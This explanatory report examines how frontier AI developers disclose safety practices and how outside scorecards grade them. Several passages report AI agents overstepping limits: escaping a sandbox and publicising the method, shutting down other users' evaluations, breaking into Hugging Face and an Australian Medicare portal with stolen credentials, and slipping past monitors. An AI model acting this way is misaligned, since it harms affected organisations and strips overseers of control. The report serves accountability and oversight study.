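# Limits of corporate transparency and missing industry-wide norms in frontier AI development

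## What frontier AI developers publish and who assesses them

Corporate transparency in frontier AI is how far the companies that build the most capable AI models let outsiders see how they test, use and safeguard them. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents that these companies write about themselves and can change at any time. A few research institutes grade the documents, some organisations test models under contract, and several governments have begun to require reports. No single set of rules covers the whole industry, so readers comparing two companies' documents often cannot tell whether the companies act differently or only report different things.

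A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Under that definition, a company that stops improving soon drops out, and a newcomer can enter at any time. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or have American parents; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France.

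The top-ranked AI model changes often. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had by then released 44 models that year. That is close to one a week, and anyone who wants to keep up with the safety documents has to read at about that pace.

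### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends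 which safeguards are sufficient, so that judgement stays inside the company.

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has published a Frontier Safety Framework. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no such framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages. It covers tests of whether the model can help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of research. A long alignment assessment then covers whether the model does what its developers and users intend. The later sections include capability scores and an appendix on ordinary safeguards, such as those for child safety.

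Companies keep editing these cards after publication. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had six entries by the end of its first month. In one, OpenAI replaced scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original run. Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body.

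A risk report is broader than a system card. Anthropic uses the term for a regular assessment of the overall risk from all of a company's models, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic does not write a new one for every release, but when a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of what has changed, usually in the system card. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In a later system card, it therefore rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low".

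Developers also publish behaviour specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how they want a model to act. The Model Spec includes principles for conversations with teenagers. Evidence on whether a model follows its specification has to come from elsewhere. For example, Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview card how well the model followed the constitution.

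An incident report is a notice to a regulator, to peers or to the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised a technical report on the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Outsiders also keep records, including the AI Incident Database, an open repository of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database's editors work from submissions and draw on journalism, so a failure inside a company will rarely appear there unless the company or a reporter discloses it.

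### From training to release

Anthropic published enough dates to trace most of Claude Mythos Preview's development and early use. During training, the company tested successive snapshots (saved versions of the unfinished model) and saw early on that the model would be unusually capable. It therefore took a step it had not taken with earlier models, keeping this one out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick checks. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed the resulting recommendation, and widespread internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic described this review in the model's card, published on 7 April, six weeks after that use began.

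Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during the internal deployment of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it took down similar evaluations belonging to every other user. Anthropic acknowledges that when it first deployed these versions, it did not know how much risk they posed, and that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic had already moved on to a later version by the time the public could read about the incidents.

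Anthropic published an update to its alignment risk assessment with the card. It gave only selected partner organisations access to the model, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to a footnote in the card, the decision to withhold general release did not stem from any requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

OpenAI disclosed information earlier in the case of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the day before, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet new security controls. The notice contained no test scores. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave scores and a formal Critical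 designation on 1 September, and the system card was published with the model's release on 3 September. A developer can therefore publish such information before release if it wants to. OpenAI said it issued the first notice because it believes in being transparent, but that reason is voluntary and gives outsiders no date by which to expect the next notice.

OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Such gaps between finishing a model and releasing it may become more common, and some models may never be released. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment.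 The sample is small, and some participants pointed to pressures to release, mainly commercial ones. Companies have little guidance on what to disclose about a finished model they have not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide such guidance, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

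### Who wants to know, and what they are asking

Users, investors, insurers and researchers all make decisions that depend on what happens inside frontier AI companies. Anthropic urged the partners that received Mythos Preview not to deploy it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse, so each partner must decide which of its systems the model can access. Investors must decide what a developer is worth; Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Insurers must decide whether to cover harm from AI, and Brundage and colleagues note that some now exclude it because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly characterised. Researchers must decide which published results to build on and which to repeat.

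Governments decide whether a model may be sold. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

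People who ask whether a developer is "transparent" or "responsible" often treat three questions as one: whether the company discloses what it does, whether its disclosures are true, and whether what it does is good enough.

In an August 2026 account of its internal monitoring, OpenAI wrote that it now requires automated monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run with tools. This is fairly good disclosure, but the public cannot inspect the logs and system settings that would show whether the monitors run on every such workload.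 Even if the account is accurate, it is unclear whether 30 minutes is fast enough to stop an agent that can write and run its own code, and the industry has no agreed limit to compare it with.

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. They argue that public information seldom allows much of either, because it rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

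How much a developer discloses does not show how safely it operates. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies published less, but the index does not measure whether their safety practices improved or worsened over that year, and either may have happened. By contrast, Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos Preview included a full and useful account of a safety check that had missed the worst problems.

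### Commitments, norms, standards and laws

Writers on AI policy use several terms for rules almost interchangeably, though the rules differ in who can change them and who can enforce them. A commitment is a public promise that a company makes and can change on its own. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally as a model approaches a stated danger threshold.

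A norm is a rule of conduct that most developers follow, expect others to follow, and face consequences for breaking. Publishing capability scores probably qualifies. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers report them, and a company that published none would struggle to persuade buyers that its model was good. Reporting on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar properties remains sparse, so a developer that omits them is not unusual.

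A standard is a written specification precise enough that an outsider can check conduct against it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which 36 per cent of respondents to a survey in the same Stanford report named as an influence on their practice. It covers management processes and sets no threshold for when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. A law is a rule that a state can enforce, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report periodically to the authorities.

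A company may define the same term one way for a voluntary commitment and another way for a law on the same subject. In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. In its separate framework for regulators, the term includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage. Anyone who reads that Anthropic considers catastrophic risk low needs to know which definition it is using.

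### How information leaves a company

The most familiar source of information about frontier AI is what developers publish themselves, which outside bodies use to compile scorecards such as the AI Safety Index. Developers also give outside evaluators access to test a model or, more ambitiously, to audit the company's claims. They usually do this under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators may publish. Under a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the company for a period, with access to its systems, staff and documents. A statute can also compel a company to hand over information it would have preferred to keep private, though often to a regulator and not to the public.

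## How public scorecards grade companies, and where the grades fail

A scorecard is an outside body's published rating of several companies. It lets a journalist or an investor compare them without reading hundreds of pages of system cards and policies. But scorecards are based mainly on public documents, so a low grade can mean either that a company takes few precautions or that it takes them and writes little about them.

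### From company documents to a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work.
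- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the companies' published policies.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers what a company publishes, which voluntary codes it has signed and how it engages with safety legislation.

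Most of the evidence is public: system cards, research papers, policies, interviews, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. The grades therefore don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. On 20 April, the institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and arrangements with outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI did not answer for the first time since the first edition.

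Staff then set out the evidence for each company in grading sheets. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, reviewers could read that Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could give useful help. The same cells for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside experts, most of them academics, graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat a whistleblowing policy as decisive while another almost ignored it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F.

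| Company | Score | Grade, Summer 2026 | Grade, Winter 2025 | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

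The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Their answers may have given reviewers more to credit, or more careful companies may have been more willing to answer. Completing the survey also counts directly, as one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that tests its models carefully could still lose credit on both indicators.

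### How far the weights matter

The scale runs from 4.0 points for an A to 0 for an F, with one point between letters, and a plus or minus moves a grade by about 0.3. Anthropic received C+ (2.3) for Risk Assessment, B- (2.7) for Current Harms, B- (2.7) for Safety Frameworks, D+ (1.3) for Existential Safety, B (3.0) for Governance and B+ (3.3) for Information Sharing, for an average of 2.55.

The published score is 2.66. Rounding probably explains the gap, because the institute appears to round each score down to the next letter grade. Anthropic received a C+ for its 2.66, although that score is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute lists it as a C in the score table but a C+ in the text of the results.

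A reader could reasonably choose not to weight the six domains equally. Someone who cares most about losing control of future systems might give Existential Safety half the total weight and each other domain a tenth. Anthropic's letter grades would then average 2.05, a C. If Information Sharing got half the weight instead, the same grades would average 2.85, a B-.

The order of the top four companies is much more robust. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's, so no set of domain weights could reverse that order on the published letters. The order lower down is fragile. Leaving out Current Harms, where xAI received an F, and averaging the letters in the other five domains moves xAI from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

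The grades also depend on who the reviewers are. The panel includes the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another member called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". They may well be right, but a panel less worried about catastrophic risk might have graded the same evidence more generously. The Future of Life Institute accepts that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements, but outsiders cannot estimate by how much because the individual grades are confidential.

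SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Its indicators cover how a company identifies and reduces risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers assign the grades in its Safety Frameworks domain, but the institute draws on SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence, so agreement between the two ratings is only weak confirmation of either.

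A framework is a plan that a company may not yet have carried out. In the institute's survey, OpenAI said implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented their frameworks, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. Yet reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ for Safety Frameworks and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers may have been right about which policy is better written, but a reader who uses the grades to judge which company has more safeguards in operation could draw the wrong conclusion.

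### Why transparency scores fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their transparency about their flagship foundation models (large models on which others can build products). It used 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

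Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Such agreement is possible because most indicators measure whether a specific piece of information is public. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many later discussed them with the team by email or in meetings. This stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, a maker of image models, scored 14. Because the index measures disclosure, not safety, a company earns the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, whether they are strict or lax. IBM earned one of its points by stating that its model cost about $10 million to build, which is useful for studying the economics of AI but has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

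The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41. These scores are not enough to show that AI companies became much more secretive in a year.

Much of the fall in the average score comes from a change in which companies the team graded. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points, to 49. The four companies added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down by more than eight points. The remaining three points or so come from the departure of companies that had scored above the 2024 average.

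Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the team rewrote most of the test. It kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from earlier ones and added 55. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as letting a developer that did not know its energy use get credit for saying so and naming the cloud provider that held the figure. No one can say how much of the fall came from the rewrite without rescoring the 2024 disclosures against the new indicators.

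All nine companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the index team had to prepare the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Across all 13 companies, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that companies release only in these reports, though companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's. It had not written its own report, and it had also replaced its flagship model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were publicly available, with one whose weights it keeps private.

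Some of the fall in the average score reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but did not disclose a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, had published a technical report for Llama 2 that described which behaviours it permitted and restricted in the model. It published neither a technical report nor such a description for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of reduced disclosure than the change in the average.

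### What a company's silence reveals

The Future of Life Institute admits it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose. It also cannot verify individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the 2025 transparency index. The rank correlation between their scores on the two indexes is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Companies that disclose more thus tend to get better safety grades, though the sample is small and the editions are about half a year apart. This may be because careful companies are more open or because reviewers reward openness itself, and the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

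The Chinese companies' grades suggest that a company that discloses little can look much worse when its own documents are the main evidence. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received an F for Risk Assessment, where reviewers depended heavily on what companies had written about their own tests. Both received a C- for Current Harms, where reviewers could also use benchmark results. That was better than Meta's D-, but the comparison is imperfect because reports of harm to children lowered Meta's grade, and such reports may be rarer for Chinese companies.

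A grader who treats every silent company as a failure will wrongly fail those that follow a precaution without disclosing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 out of 100 companies follow some precaution, such as testing every model before staff can use it. Thirty of them disclose it, and no other company claims to follow it. Of the 70 companies that say nothing, 20 do follow the precaution, so the grader will be wrong about 29 per cent of the silent companies.

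Now suppose that only 20 per cent of the companies that follow the precaution disclose it. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 follow it, so the probability that a silent company follows the precaution rises to 0.44. That is close to the 0.50 we would have assumed before reading any disclosures, so we now learn very little from silence. If a scorecard gave one point for each disclosure, the total would also have fallen from 30 to 10, even though just as many companies follow the precaution as before.

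False claims make the problem worse. Let *p* be the share of companies that follow the precaution, *d* the share of those companies that disclose it, and *f* the share of the other companies that falsely claim to follow it. Then:

- the probability that a company claiming the precaution follows it is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*);
- the probability that a silent company follows it is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

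With half of companies following the precaution, the results are:

| Followers that disclose | Others that claim falsely | Probability that a claimant follows it | Probability that a silent company follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, companies are equally likely to report the precaution whether or not they have it, so an outsider can't learn from the documents which companies do. This can happen without outright lying, because a vague statement that a company "tests for misuse" has much the same effect if its tests are too weak to find anything.

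A company's silence is more suspicious when disclosure would be easy and low-risk. Any company with a whistleblowing policy can put it on its website, so failing to publish one is fairly good evidence that the policy is missing or weak. Details of how a company protects its model weights from theft are more sensitive, so silence about them is weaker evidence of poor protection. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies' spending on that protection because they rarely disclose it. This is sensible, but it means a potentially important safeguard has no effect on the grade.

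How likely companies are to disclose information also varies by country. Chinese law requires some security assessments and filings, which the institute notes may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. A Chinese company may therefore have told regulators things it has not told the public. But the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address frontier AI risks, so the tests for dangerous capabilities that are missing from public disclosures may be missing from the filings too.

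Even careful graders sometimes miss information that a company has publicly disclosed. Wan and colleagues searched for six companies' disclosures themselves and also used an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its results.

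Positive claims can be just as hard to assess. In the Safety Index survey, Z.ai ticked all five items on a list of emergency measures, including a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to roll back to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. The reviewers credited it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. Readers can't tell from the index whether the answers are true, though there is no particular reason to think they are false.

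Whistleblowing is one of the few areas where reviewers could compare companies' policies with outside evidence of their conduct, much of it from journalists. They found that conduct did not match policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Journalists tend to look where they expect trouble, so other policies may not be as unreliable. The comparison does show that outside evidence can considerably change reviewers' view of a company.

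### Whether grades change what companies do

The best argument for scorecards is that grading every company on the same questions makes omissions easy to see, and a company that dislikes its grade may disclose more to improve it. This holds even if the grades are inaccurate. Giving no credit for undisclosed information makes sense as a way to encourage disclosure, but it would be a poor way to estimate how safe a company is.

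The transparency index provides fairly good evidence that companies disclose more when asked. In 2024, companies submitted reports on themselves for the first time and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Part of that year's jump in scores therefore reflected a real increase in what the public could learn, though much of the new information concerned matters such as labour and usage policies, not catastrophic risk. The 2025 edition also led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their model weights.

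The Safety Index survey has also drawn out useful facts. OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal use of the model. The public could not have learned this from a grade alone, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment beforehand. But OpenAI drew specific criticism for its frank answer, whereas a company that left the question blank gave reviewers less to criticise. Unless graders penalise blanks at least as heavily as bad answers, companies have a reason to say less next time.

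Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a transparency report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Companies apparently saw little harm to themselves in refusing. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

It is harder to show that scorecards improve safety practices. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, one rose by at least a letter step, four fell and three stayed the same. The editions are not strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use and brought in a new reviewer. Even so, if grades put strong pressure on companies, one would expect more improvement than this. While the institute was grading them, several of the leading companies also weakened their pledges to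 pause development.

Only Meta's grade rose. The company published a more detailed safety framework and ran more evaluations. These are real improvements, and the institute may deserve some credit for them. But reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to AI risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, and the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States. Without a comparable group of ungraded companies, no one can tell how much the grades contributed.

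Scorecards may do more to discourage very low scores than to encourage high ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from an excellent one. The scores fit this explanation, but the five companies also have similar businesses and trade secrets, which could produce the same result.

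Customers may have more influence than a scorecard's compilers, who can only lower a company's grade. A business that can't get an answer can buy from someone else. The four companies in the index that sell their models mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues think business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products.

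## What companies keep inside, and why voluntary disclosure stops short

Business customers can ask hard questions about the model they are buying, but they have less reason to ask about a model the developer never sells or an alarm its staff looked into and dismissed. An unsold model and a dismissed alarm both played a part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Practices that outsiders cannot see

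Public documents contain little about seven practices that matter a great deal to safety. Good evidence about each usually exists, but most of it is internal to the company.

| Practice | Evidence that would show what a company does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Dated records of which staff and automated systems used each model, and with what permissions | Infrastructure and security teams |
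| Monitoring of internal agents | Share of runs monitored, results of tests on known misbehaviour, time from alert to response | Security staff and the teams that build the monitors |
| Protection of model weights | Lists of who can read the weights, records of copying, reports from hired penetration testers | Security staff, the testers, cloud providers |
| Training changes | Settings and reward rules for each training run, with a log of changes | Research teams |
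| Computing power for safety work | Computing hours by project, with a definition of "safety" | Infrastructure and finance staff |
| Release decisions | The safety staff's recommendation, written dissents and the final decision | Executives and the board |
| Near misses | Alerts and incident records, including those closed without action | Security staff, evaluation contractors, sometimes the organisations affected |

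A system card normally accompanies a release, so a model the company never plans to release may not get one. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI writes that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few staff used. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In 2026, an unreleased Anthropic research model roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5 also broke into a real company's systems, in its case during a test.

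Knowing that a company monitors its agents is not enough, because staff may not act on a monitor's alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Monitors can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents, one type missed the most worrying case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. An outsider would therefore want to see how a monitor performs on known failures and what staff did after each alert.

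Records about model weights are among the most sensitive a company has. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI later moved the weights of the research model and related models into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. Before the attack, the public could not check where those copies were or which accounts could access them.

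Training changes are just as hard to follow from outside. OpenAI disclosed that its research model had trained while agents had an unintended message board and unintended internet access, so the model may have learned from a fault in its training environment. Anthropic searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the cause of the bad reasoning in its own incidents. It found no single root cause, and nobody outside the company can repeat the search. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

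Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now spends a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on alignment, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That figure depends on what OpenAI counts as alignment, because training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product. OpenAI gave more specific figures for its review of past agent runs, which uses around 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. That works out to about $3 per processor per hour, which outsiders can at least compare with rental prices.

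The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group on release decisions. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board independently oversees safety and security. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives. These accounts don't show outsiders how often leaders have overruled safety staff, if ever, but minutes and written dissents would.

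A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. In May, for example, one of OpenAI's agents tried to attack an internal server to get files for a spreadsheet task, and failed. Records of such failures can change an assessment of a model long after its release. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it had seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January. This doesn't prove METR right, because the released model may have behaved better than the early version. But Anthropic already had the transcript of a serious failure in its records while both organisations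 were judging the risk.

### How late the public learned of the 2026 incidents

Three sets of incidents in 2026 are dated well enough to show where the delays arose. Most of the dates below come from the companies' own reports, but the Medicare dates come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and press reports of OpenAI's testimony.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
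|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal access | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's first three reported breaches | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth reported breach | January | August | Not stated | September |

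Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that two matched credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI told the public a day later.

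OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the message board's significance. On 5 July, after a server that supplied software packages to the agents had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the missed signs in its technical report of 26 August, three months after the internal team noticed the message board.

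The public learned about the attack in stages. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had accessed accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it covered only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

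Disclosure was slower at every stage in the Medicare case. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed personal information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

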